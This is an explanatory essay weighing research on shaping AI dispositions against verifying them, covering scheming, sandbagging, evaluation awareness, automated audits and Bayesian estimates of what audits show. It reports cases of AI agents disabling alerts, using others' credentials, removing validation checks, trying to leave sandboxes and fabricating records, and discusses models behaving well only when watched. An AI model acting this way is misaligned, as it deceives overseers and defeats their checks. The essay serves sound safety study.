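# Verifying AI dispositions or shaping them: where alignment research effort should go

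## What shaping and verifying a disposition mean

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Some look for better ways to train a model to behave well, while others look for ways to find out what training has produced.

Suppose a company has a model rewrite the software that controls who may use its computing cluster. The new code is faster than the old code and passes every test the company runs, but it is too long and intricate for the company's engineers to follow. They have to decide whether to install it even though they cannot rule out a serious mistake or a backdoor by reading it.

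More work on training might have made the model more likely to write honest and careful code where no one can review it. With more work on checking, the engineers might learn whether the model they already have is likely to do so. Nearly everyone in the field wants some of each, but they disagree about where additional effort would do more good.

### Disposition, shaping, verification and assurance

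A model's disposition is its stable tendency to act in certain ways for certain reasons, including in situations nobody has tested. The reasons matter because different tendencies can produce the same action. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an overview of the company's testing methods, mentions an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that disabled security alerts. According to OpenAI, a user had told the agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this covered monitoring notifications too. A model trying to escape notice would have disabled the same alerts, but it would behave differently afterwards, and its developers would have to fix a different problem.

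In a September 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used "motivations" for nearly the same thing. He meant the criteria by which an AI system chooses among the options it is aware of. He added that this assumes nothing about consciousness, and the same is true of "disposition" here.

Shaping is any training or data choice that developers make to give a model a particular disposition. Verification is gathering evidence about which disposition a trained model has. That evidence can be stronger or weaker, and it rarely amounts to proof. Assurance is justified confidence, strong enough to act on, that a model will behave safely where nobody can check it. Shaping can succeed without producing assurance. The model that wrote the cluster software may be trustworthy even if the engineers have no good grounds for thinking so. Successful verification can also leave the engineers less confident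 than before, if they find a bad disposition.

Verifying a disposition is different from checking a single output. An engineer who proves that a model's new code is correct learns rather little about what the model will write tomorrow, and a well-disposed model can make an honest mistake. Verifying a disposition also differs from measuring capability, which is what a model can do when it tries. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a model may underperform on purpose (researchers call this sandbagging), and its low score then reflects its disposition rather than its ability. Restricting what a model can do, for instance by running its code in a sealed environment, limits the damage from a bad disposition but doesn't reveal whether the model has one.

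### Generalization without room for mistakes

If developers could test a model in every situation that matters, a record of its behaviour would be enough, and they would not need to know its disposition. OpenAI acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and that it relies on proxies. In a 2025 essay, the sixth in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes a narrower gap that further testing could not close.

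Carlsmith divides the inputs a model may face into safe and dangerous ones, where an "input" is the whole environment in which the model acts, not only the text someone types. An input is dangerous if it gives the model an option with a real chance of ending human control. On safe inputs, developers can train and test a model, see it fail, and try again. They cannot safely test whether it would turn down a catastrophic option, because the test would risk the catastrophe, and nobody could retrain the model after a full loss of control. They must therefore infer how the model will act on dangerous inputs from how it acts on safe ones, and the inference has to be right the first time. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Later models and new kinds of dangerous situation each require another such inference, although a first success would be some evidence that the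 method works.

Confidence about untested situations can be reasonable. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt after testing enough of the parts and building enough close analogues. A model also only needs to be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one that someone could imagine.

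Carlsmith names five complications that make advanced AI a harder case than Bob:

- Developers may be unable to judge behaviour even on safe inputs, as with the cluster software. Their errors then feed into training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so a coding model that tampers with its tests unnoticed will learn to tamper. This is an instance of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score by a route the developer did not intend.
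- Developers may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away. Jailbreaks, the prompts with which users talk a model out of its rules, are a familiar example.
- Some safe situations are out of reach. Nobody can observe how a model behaves after a real cure for cancer, and tasks that last for months yield few trials.
- The model may work against the people testing it. The paradigm is scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers in order to pursue them later.
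- The model's internal computation is largely opaque, so developers cannot simply look up why it did something.

Safe inputs also become rarer as models improve, because a sufficiently skilled hacker or manipulator has dangerous options almost anywhere. Carlsmith would therefore prefer that developers raise a model's capabilities while it is still confined, and study it there, rather than face a new model and a new danger at the same time. He proposes four steps for bridging the gap, and expects the hardest to be ruling out that the model is faking good behaviour.

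He is more cautious about what follows from ordinary training errors. He regards it as an open question whether a model that learnt to cheat on coding tasks would also try to seize power when it could. Engineers therefore cannot conclude that a model is dangerous from a few past bad habits, but they also cannot say with much precision which training flaws are safe to leave uncorrected.

### Evidence about the output and evidence about the process

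Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls an evaluation output-focused to the extent that it examines the output, and process-focused to the extent that it examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking into its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. The engineers can use both kinds of evidence to evaluate the cluster software. Reading and running the code is output-focused. Process-focused evidence includes how the model was trained, how it behaved on similar jobs that they could check, and what its internal computations look like.

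Most real judgements mix the two, which is easy to overlook. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is also assuming that the suspect could not have invented so much consistent detail. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

Another of his examples is similar to the case of the cluster software. A manager's code review may be good enough to catch innocent bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review can still suffice if the manager has separate grounds for believing that the employee is hiding nothing. Such grounds are often available for human colleagues, since people usually have some reason to think that a colleague is trying to do the job well, but they are harder to find for a model. Verifying a model's disposition provides the process-focused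 evidence needed to supplement a weak review of its output.

Carlsmith treats collecting such evidence as a study of how behaviour generalizes. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1, see whether it also does well on level 2, and treat the result as evidence about level 3. The method depends on the model not manipulating the result, since a scheming model could do honest work at level 2 because people can grade it there.

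Good evidence about a model's disposition does not show that its work is correct. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research done by AI agents could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not scheming, because many of the tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Software usually has clearer criteria, so this is probably less of a concern for the cluster code, but a model that is trying its best may still have misunderstood what the access rules were for.

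One can also evaluate the training procedure instead of the individual model. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI proposes doing this with varied simulations that have specific criteria for failure.

### The main methods

Much shaping relies on feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. In a cheaper variant, another AI system compares the answers.

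Developers also write down how a model should behave, in a constitution or model specification. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* (2026) describes the usual next step as training the model on examples of the desired behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing its specification. It reports that two models trained on the same examples can then adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents. If so, knowing which examples a model was trained on is not enough to know its disposition. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes a related approach that uses fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably and trains the model to explain why some actions are better than others.

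Character training tries to shape a model's whole personality. *Open Character Training* (2025) starts with a handwritten constitution for a persona, trains the model to prefer answers that fit the constitution, and then trains it on generated text in which it reflects on its own character.

Among verification methods, behavioural tests place a model in a fixed set of situations and score its responses against set criteria, so that developers can compare models. An alignment audit is a more open-ended search for unwanted goals or behaviours. OpenAI, for example, lets AI auditors alter a task, watch how the model responds, and adapt the next attempt. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations rather than its outputs. Some of this work traces mechanisms in detail, and some builds simple detectors, called probes, for internal activity that accompanies something like dishonesty.

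A single verification exercise may draw on several of these. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that brings four outside organisations into the company to evaluate its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about training is process-focused. The claim about detectable reasoning supports the others, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed it. All four could be true of a model that would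 still subvert oversight in some untested situation, so the exercise can raise confidence but cannot provide proof.

### Two hard cases

The definitions above assume that each model has one disposition. That is doubtful for a model that acts through several personas, such as a careful assistant in ordinary conversation and a more reckless character under unusual instructions. *Open Character Training* applied one recipe to eleven personas, using small, freely available models, so a model's original training seems to leave much of its later character open.

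One could attribute the disposition to the persona and say that the assistant is honest, whatever other characters the model can play. This is convenient for shaping, which often aims at a particular character, but it gives the engineers little assurance, because they depend on the model that wrote the cluster software, whichever persona it was playing. For their purposes, the disposition has to belong to the whole model, as a pattern in which personas appear in which circumstances and how each one acts. Verification then becomes a larger task, since even good evidence about the assistant doesn't show what brings out the other personas. There may also be no stable pattern to find. In that case the model has no disposition in this sense, and a test result is a record of past behaviour with no clear bearing on the next case.

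A model with messy drives is not necessarily unsafe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) suggests that whatever safe generalization current systems show may already come from a tangle of strange drives, and that a similar tangle might work in more powerful systems too. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. This supports shaping more than verification. People trust Bob partly because they know what people are like, and that knowledge is a poor guide to a mind that works differently from a human one.

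The other hard case is a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check. Carlsmith's talk gives the example of an office worker who could embezzle money. Security measures, the law and social pressure make theft less attractive, so the employer does not rely on the worker's good character alone. A model in the worker's position has a definite disposition to behave well when detection is likely. It may have no plan until an unguarded opportunity comes along, so it need not be scheming in Carlsmith's sense, which requires a strategy for gaining power. Nor need it meet the wider definition in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al.), which counts any covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective.

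While the checks are real, this model and a model that is honest throughout will behave alike, and an employer might reasonably be content with either. They behave differently when the model believes that nobody can check, as it might with code that no engineer can follow. Assurance is confidence about exactly those situations, so the engineers need to know which of the two models they have. An ordinary test is poorly suited to establishing this because a model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves. To distinguish the two models, a tester needs either evidence about the model's reasons that does not come from its behaviour under observation, or a test that the model mistakes for real work. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial.

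## The argument that unverified training gives little assurance

Suppose the engineers learn that their model's developer used the best training methods available, and that the model has behaved well on every job anyone could check. They might still hesitate to install its code, because a model that is honest only when someone may be watching would have the same record. The case for spending the next unit of research effort on verification starts from this hesitation. It has four premises and a conclusion:

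1. Once people cannot judge a model's outputs, safety rests on the model's disposition.
2. Good behaviour on the cases people can check fits several dispositions.
3. A training method that improves such behaviour does not show which disposition it produced.
4. Relying on a powerful model requires assurance.
5. The next unit of effort should therefore go to verification.

### When people cannot judge the output

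As long as the engineers can read the code and find its faults, why the model wrote it matters little to them, because they can delete a backdoor whatever the motive. When nobody can follow the code, the company depends on the model not having written a backdoor.

An optimist may doubt that this point will ever arrive, because people can use other AI systems to judge work that they could not judge alone. Carlsmith discusses this possibility under the name scalable oversight. Developers might take a slightly weaker model that they already trust and have many copies of it spend a long time examining a difficult task in pieces. He considers it an open question how far this can go as the gap in capability between the reviewer and the reviewed model grows. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human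 auditors with AI assistance did not tell sabotaged research projects from honest ones significantly better than chance, although the best AI systems working alone may have done somewhat better.

AI review also moves the problem to another model, because engineers need some grounds for trusting the model that reads the first one's code. Safety still depends on a model's disposition, though the reviewer may be a weaker model that is easier to study.

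Errors of judgement also affect training, and Carlsmith is particularly worried about developers who cannot tell when their judgement starts to fail. This is a reason to look for training methods that do not depend on accurate scores, as well as for better checks.

### One record, several possible reasons

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares a well-behaved model to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly pursuing power and influence, and so does "the right thing for the wrong reasons". A performance review will not expose the spy, who needs good reviews to stay and be promoted.

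Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a reason to think that many different goals could lead to the same behaviour. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a model with almost any ambitious goal has a motive to do well, so its good performance is weak evidence of which goal it has.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two possible dispositions θ and θ′ equivalent under a finite set of behavioural tests E if P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every set of results D that the tests could produce, where P<sub>θ</sub>(D) is the probability of D under disposition θ. No analysis of the test results can distinguish equivalent dispositions, but they may lead to quite different actions outside the tests. If a model can pick up cues that it is being tested, a perfect score shows only that its disposition belongs to a set that all comply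 under those tests.

To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because he trained the model to behave this way, the example does not show how often ordinary training produces this behaviour. He also stresses that behavioural tests remain informative, since they find real failures and establish how a model behaves within the tested range.

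The obvious problem with this premise is that an explanation can fit the evidence and still be unlikely. Most employees with good reviews are not spies, and Carlsmith is confident in his friend Bob without having ruled out every sinister explanation of Bob's kindness. Developers can also test a model far more thoroughly than anyone tests a friend. Carlsmith imagines a button that researchers could press after each change to a model's training to get a summary of its behaviour across every safe input. Many experiments on models can run at computer speed, while experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically constrained.

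The same objection has a technical version. Neural networks could fit their training examples in many ways, and many of those would fail on new examples. Someone who only counted the possibilities would expect training to find one of the failures (this is called overfitting), but in practice networks often do well on new examples. Training may likewise have built-in biases that favour honest dispositions. Carlsmith, replying to a critic, accepts that reasoning from ignorance about these biases would have led people to take overfitting seriously, but he is not convinced that this would have been unreasonable before the evidence came in. That evidence came from testing networks on new examples, which was easy and safe. Developers cannot safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to end human control.

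Uncertainty about a disposition comes in degrees, and researchers can try to measure it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that infers which reward function (a formal description of a model's objective) best explains the model's behaviour. The method processes the data in rounds, each starting from the previous round's conclusion. If the range of plausible reward functions narrows, the ambiguity is shrinking; if it widens, the data may conflict or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. More rounds will not separate two dispositions that are equivalent in Santos-Grueiro's sense, but they can rule out many others.

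The premise is therefore true but weaker than it looks. A good record is consistent with several dispositions, and the engineers still need to know how probable each one is. They know a good deal about how often human colleagues turn out to be spies, but they have no comparable data for models with capabilities that no earlier model had.

### What an improvement after training shows

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines developers who notice early signs of deception in their AI systems. One system, asked to make a website faster, instead falsifies the figures for its loading time. The developers change the training and then see fewer such incidents. Karnofsky offers three explanations:

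- The systems have become less deceptive.
- They have become better at deceiving, so that the developers notice less of it.
- They have become better at working out when they would be caught, and deceive only when they would not be.

Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while many of his competitors failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career and run a very sophisticated operation to hide it. Karnofsky adds that a model which deceives only when it expects to get away with it could still be useful, as long as people audit enough of its real work.

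His second problem, named after King Lear, remains even if the good behaviour is sincere for now. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was deciding how to divide his kingdom and turned on him once they had power. Karnofsky also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and by understanding the device that recognised the laboratory. Neither method is easy to apply to AI. Nobody should test a model by giving it a real chance to disempower people, and its internal workings may be too opaque for anyone to find the equivalent of the device.

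He contrasts this with car safety, where a test crash gives a fairly good idea of what a real crash would do because the car is not trying to pass the test.

Marks and colleagues write that developers can train a model to show particular behaviours but lack control over what objectives it learns as a result. They ran into this problem while building a deliberately flawed model for an auditing experiment. Although they had designed the flaw themselves, they had to test the model on cases outside its training to confirm which objective it had learned.

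A defender of shaping can fairly object that this argument treats all training as equally suspect. Punishing a model whenever someone catches it lying gives it an incentive to lie better, but training it on documents that explain why honesty matters does not obviously do so. If a developer has good reason to think that a method usually produces honest models, then a model trained with that method is more likely to be honest, even before anyone has tested it.

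This is a good objection, and it limits what the premise can claim. All three of Karnofsky's explanations predict fewer incidents, so a drop in incidents is little evidence for one over the others. It mainly rules out that the training had no effect. Anyone who favours the first explanation must rely on what they already know about the method. That knowledge can be sound, but it has to come from something other than the drop in incidents. Medical schools, for example, earned their reputation because people could see what happened to the patients.

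### Whether reliance requires assurance

People rely on one another with much less than assurance, and they may reasonably ask why AI should meet a higher standard. Carlsmith separates two standards. The first is that developers should be able to trust an AI at least as much as they would trust a human in the same position. He thinks this may not be very hard to meet for an AI of roughly human ability, because developers can test it more extensively and shape it more directly than they could any person. The second is how likely disaster is in absolute terms, which he says is what matters in the end. Few people would give even a good friend the option to take over the world, so a model that is more trustworthy than a human might still not be safe enough.

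Karnofsky uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra to show how badly hiring a person can go. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without references or trusted advisers. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money. The child has to design the interviews and work trials used to choose among them.

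A more serious challenge is that declining to use a model carries risks too. *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers a responsible developer with strong evidence that its model is scheming. The developer might still use the model if doing so would drastically reduce the danger from other AI systems already in use. The essay reserves this for desperate circumstances and calls for an independent group to approve it. In such a case the developer needs an estimate of the model's danger that is good enough to compare with the danger of doing without it, rather than assurance that the model is safe. Verification could supply that estimate, but a fairly rough one might be enough.

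If developers instead hold to a strict standard, they cannot yet meet it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out what a safety case would need to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper concludes that developers have not yet confidently satisfied many of the necessary assumptions, and that doing so will require progress on several open research problems. Carlsmith suspects that there may always be some element of stepping into the unknown. If he is right, a strict reading of the premise supports not relying on such models at all, whichever kind of research gets more effort.

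### From the need for assurance to the next unit of effort

Even if relying on a powerful model requires assurance, it does not follow that the next researcher should work on verification. A town that needs clean water has a reason to spend its next pound on testing only if testing will do more good than another filter. The argument is missing the premise that an additional unit of verification research would do more good than an additional unit of shaping research. The need for assurance does not establish this, particularly if verification is important but very hard to improve.

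A check is also worth running only if some possible result would change a decision. If the engineers' manager will install the new code regardless of an audit's results, the audit cannot protect the cluster.

Some findings may fail this condition even when they are correct. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a detector that examines a model's internal computations and reports deception, even though no person can see anything wrong with what the model did. The essay argues that such a report is unlikely to persuade a company to take expensive action, even if the method has strong theoretical and empirical support, because people would probably want to see behaviour they could understand. Researchers who build such detectors might therefore do better to use them to find inputs on which the model visibly misbehaves.

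The same essay gives several reasons to detect misalignment even when the company will not stop using the model:

- Researchers can try out ways of preventing misalignment and use the detector to see which ones work.
- The staff who believe the result can take more precautions.
- The result may trigger a commitment that the company made in advance.
- Evidence that convinces only some people can still raise support for safety work a little.

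These decisions matter, though less than whether to release a model. The first uses verification to guide shaping, so some of verification's value depends on having training methods to compare.

*Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers how research priorities should change if companies will keep using models they know to be scheming. Research that makes scheming less likely becomes more valuable, because a scheming model will do more harm if it stays in use. Detecting scheming becomes less valuable, but it still helps because a company that knows its model is scheming may use it more cautiously. The case for verification therefore depends partly on whether anyone in companies or governments has the authority and the will to stop an unsafe model from being used.

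Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes the simplest response to catching a model in an escape attempt, which is to stop using it. Stopping can prevent a disaster, but it is the only option if nobody knows how to train a better replacement. The more useful the model is, the more people lose by stopping, and the harder it is for them not to start using it again. A good remedy would make people more willing to act on a bad result, so progress in shaping dispositions can make checks more useful. Carlsmith similarly argues that detecting scheming is not enough, because developers eventually have to prevent it.

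### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how training and auditing contribute to confidence. All of its inputs are illustrative unless a source is named. It uses Bayes' rule in the form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a model is safe divided by the chance that it is unsafe, as estimated before an audit. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a safe model would produce the audit's result divided by the chance that an unsafe one would.

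Suppose developers are 80% confident that a model is safe, which is odds of 4:1. Their audit flags 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises them to 9:1 and the developers' confidence to 90%. Better training that raised their initial confidence from 80% to 90% would have achieved the same result without an audit.

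If the audit catches only 20% of unsafe models, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and leaves the developers only about 82% confident. If it catches 80% rather than the original 60%, a pass gives odds of 18:1, twice those from the original audit. The developers could also have doubled the odds by keeping the original audit and raising the prior from 80% to about 89%.

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* contains a similar calculation about searching hard for inputs on which a model behaves very badly. It also starts from a 20% chance that the model is unsafe, here meaning that it is scheming. To reduce the overall chance of releasing a schemer to 1%, the test would have to block 95% of schemers. If it also blocked 10% of other models, a pass would need to multiply the odds that a model is not scheming by roughly 20 (exactly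 18). The essay suggests that this kind of testing might multiply the odds by 2 but would struggle to reach 10. Even a technique that gave the right answer 90% of the time for both schemers and other models would multiply them by only 9.

Shenoy and colleagues found that, at one cut-off, auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged research projects and 31% of honest ones. The table includes these rates alongside the other cases, but they are only a rough guide to what an audit of dispositions might achieve, because the auditors were examining projects rather than models.

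| Case | Prior confidence | Unsafe cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | A pass multiplies the odds by | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 60% | 10% | 2.25 | 90% |
| Detection falls | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1.1 | 82% |
| Misses halved | 80% | 80% | 10% | 4.5 | 95% |
| Better training, original audit | 89% | 60% | 10% | 2.25 | 95% |
| Rates from Shenoy and colleagues | 80% | 51% | 31% | 1.4 | 85% |
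| Redwood Research's target | 80% | 95% | 10% | 18 | 99% |

The two ways of doubling the odds are symmetric because an unsafe model reaches users only if training produces it and the audit then misses it. The risk therefore depends on the product of the two rates, and halving either has about the same effect. Where to put additional effort then depends on which rate researchers could halve more easily, and the formula doesn't include how hard each is to reduce.

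Of a thousand hypothetical models with an 80% prior of being safe, 800 are safe and 200 are not. The audit flags 120 of the unsafe models and 80 of the safe ones. Of the 800 models that pass, 90% are safe, compared with 40% of the 200 that fail, and the average over all of them is still 80%. Carlsmith discusses the underlying principle, in connection with AI risk in general, that a person with consistent beliefs should not expect new evidence to push those beliefs in a direction they can already predict. An audit sorts the models without making any of them safer. Developers who act on it release 80 unsafe models instead of the 200 they would release if they ignored it, but they also hold back 80 safe ones. Better training that raised the safe share to 90% would reduce the number of unsafe models to 100 without anyone having to act on a warning.

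Training and auditing can also interfere with each other. Suppose a new training method makes 100 of the 200 unsafe models safe, but only ones that the audit would have caught anyway. The audit still misses the same 80 models as before, so it catches only 20 of the 100 that remain unsafe. After a pass, the developers can be about 91% confident that a model is safe, hardly better than the 90% they had before the new method. If they assumed that the audit still worked as well as before, they would claim 95%. If Karnofsky's second explanation is right, and training teaches a model to hide its deception, the result would be worse still, because the audit would catch fewer unsafe models without any model having become safer.

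Researchers disagree about whether detection will get worse as models improve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines a simplified mathematical model in which the alignment that auditors measure can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero, if audits weaken as AI systems grow. The paper describes such weakening as plausible for behaviour selected to evade audits. If detection instead improves with scale, the gap between measured and true alignment can close. These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not show whether detection actually worsens or improves with scale. Tom Davidson, commenting on the Alignment Forum, is more hopeful about detection. He expects developers to find evidence of scheming if it exists, because they can use weaker models to design tests for the next generation. He argues that a new model would have to be much smarter than the test's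 designer to defeat the test at the first attempt.

### Where the 80% came from

The calculation began with developers who were already 80% confident, and the audit raised their confidence only to 90%.

Such a number could come from an argument about how training works. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at 25% for goal-directed AI systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with baseline methods. He studied the question at length, but he describes the figure as a subjective probability, and an informed person could choose a rather different one. If the developers started from 60% instead of 80%, the same audit would leave them at 77%.

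A track record would be a firmer basis, for example if about four in five of the many earlier models trained with the same method had turned out to be safe. But someone would have had to check which of those models were safe, and those checks have the weaknesses that Santos-Grueiro describes. The claim that better training raises the prior to 90% has the same problem. The new method may produce safer models, and the world benefits if it does, even if no one can show it, but developers need some evidence that it works better than the old one to be justified in raising their confidence. At least part of the assurance that seems to come from training therefore comes from earlier verification.

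Earlier models may also be a poor guide to later ones. Karnofsky compares studying today's systems to testing human medicine only on mice. He thought this problem would ease as more capable systems became available to study, and Carlsmith notes that researchers have since seen models behave in ways at least close to scheming. Karnofsky still worries about systems far beyond human ability, which he compares to first contact with extraterrestrials. A record of four safe models in five is weak evidence about a model that can do things none of the others could.

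The 80% may also rest on earlier tests of the model that developers are about to audit, in which case they risk counting the same evidence twice. Multiplying the odds by 2.25 is correct only if the audit would still miss just 40% of the unsafe models that passed those tests. Passing two fully independent audits of this quality would raise the developers' confidence from 80% to about 95%. If the second audit gives every model the same result as the first, their confidence stays at 90%. Models that pass one behavioural test for the wrong reasons may well pass the next one too, so a second check is most useful when it uses a different kind of evidence.

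## What behavioural tests can confirm

A behavioural test records what a model did in a set of situations. As the earlier calculation showed, the value of a good record depends on how often an unsafe model would produce the same one. Developers now run many such tests and leave much of the work to other AI models.

### Automated auditing

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls automated auditing the company's best overall assessment of how aligned its models are. An audit has four steps:

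1. A researcher gives an auditor model a scenario in which to examine another model, the target. The target might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, for example, or face an imminent shutdown unless people come to harm.
2. The auditor sets up the scenario and tries to get the target to misbehave.
3. The target responds, and the exchange between the two models becomes a transcript.
4. A separate judge model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

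On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Leike writes that OpenAI's and Google's models improved over roughly the same period, and that GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. He credits fairly simple changes to training, and adds that fixed tests and users' impressions also suggest that alignment has improved.

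Leike also calls the metric "very imperfect". A score depends on which scenarios the researchers thought of and on what the judge counts as misbehaviour. It also does not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the auditor is trying to provoke misbehaviour. The scores are better suited to comparing models tested by the same auditor.

Evaluation awareness could distort even that comparison if newer models have become better at recognising audits. Anthropic estimated the size of this effect with white-box methods, which work on a model's internal computations. While developing Opus 4.5, its researchers also found and removed a dataset that was causing much of the awareness. The final model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If awareness had been concealing a lot of bad behaviour, removing its source should have exposed some of it. However, other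 changes in training may have reduced misalignment at the same time. Leike's best guess is that awareness has some effect, but that it is small compared with the progress between models. He says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a problem in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that would remain even if no model ever recognised a test. A system card (a developer's report of a model's test results) described running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. The developer seems to follow an implicit rule of training until a snapshot passes enough tests, then releasing it. Under that rule, the released model will have passed enough tests whatever its disposition, so it is no longer clear that passing is evidence of alignment.

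The audit in the earlier calculation passed 40% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a pass raised the developers' confidence that their model was safe from 80% to 90%. Suppose that after a failure they can adjust the training and retest, up to twice, and that each adjustment gives the model a fresh chance of passing without making it safer. An unsafe model will then pass at least once about 78% of the time, and a safe one almost always, so a pass raises their confidence only to about 84%. A pass would justify more confidence if the adjustments did make models safer, but to find out whether they did, the developers would need tests that had played no part in the training.

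### Fixed tests, real use and adversarial auditors

In December 2026, OpenAI described its approach, which combines three kinds of measurement on the view that together they provide stronger evidence than any one alone.

OpenAI's fixed tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents get around explicit refusals of permission, hide obstacles from users, destroy or expose data, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Repeating them on each new model shows whether a known problem has returned. OpenAI often builds such tests after it identifies a failure, so they are weaker on failures nobody has seen yet. A model may also recognise the tests.

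The second kind of evidence comes from watching models during training and in real work. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and the results help it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This covers a much wider range of situations than fixed tests do, but OpenAI lists several drawbacks:

- Users and tasks change over time, which makes it hard to compare one model with another.
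- A rare failure may take a long time to appear.
- Monitors can miss misbehaviour.
- Safeguards that block an action also prevent anyone from learning what the model would have done next.
- The company's researchers do not use models in the way that other people do.

Deployment simulation falls between these two approaches. The developer takes anonymised conversations that people had with an earlier model and has a new model continue them from the same point. If a conversation involved software tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared the behaviour this method predicted for GPT-5.4 with the model's behaviour after release. Thirteen categories of behaviour changed in frequency by a factor of more than 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Predictions based on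 a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right for 7, about as many as would be expected by chance.

The simulated conversations also raised suspicions of a test about as rarely as real ones did. That advantage may not last, because inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal the simulation. As OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot get the data that would make their tests most informative.

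For failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, OpenAI uses auditor agents with a lot of computing power. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, trying to leave a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such an audit shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the auditor has searched for the conditions that produce it. OpenAI therefore checks the findings and turns some of them into fixed tests for comparing models.

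### When the model recognises the test

In an OpenAI study, all six models tested respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, although one would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better than usual. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the test results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The differences ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

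Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. The purpose that a model inferred for the test seems to have mattered more. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model inferred the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when it assumed that the test measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that a model reads. A model that assumes this has a reason to ignore a warning, since the warning might be the attack.

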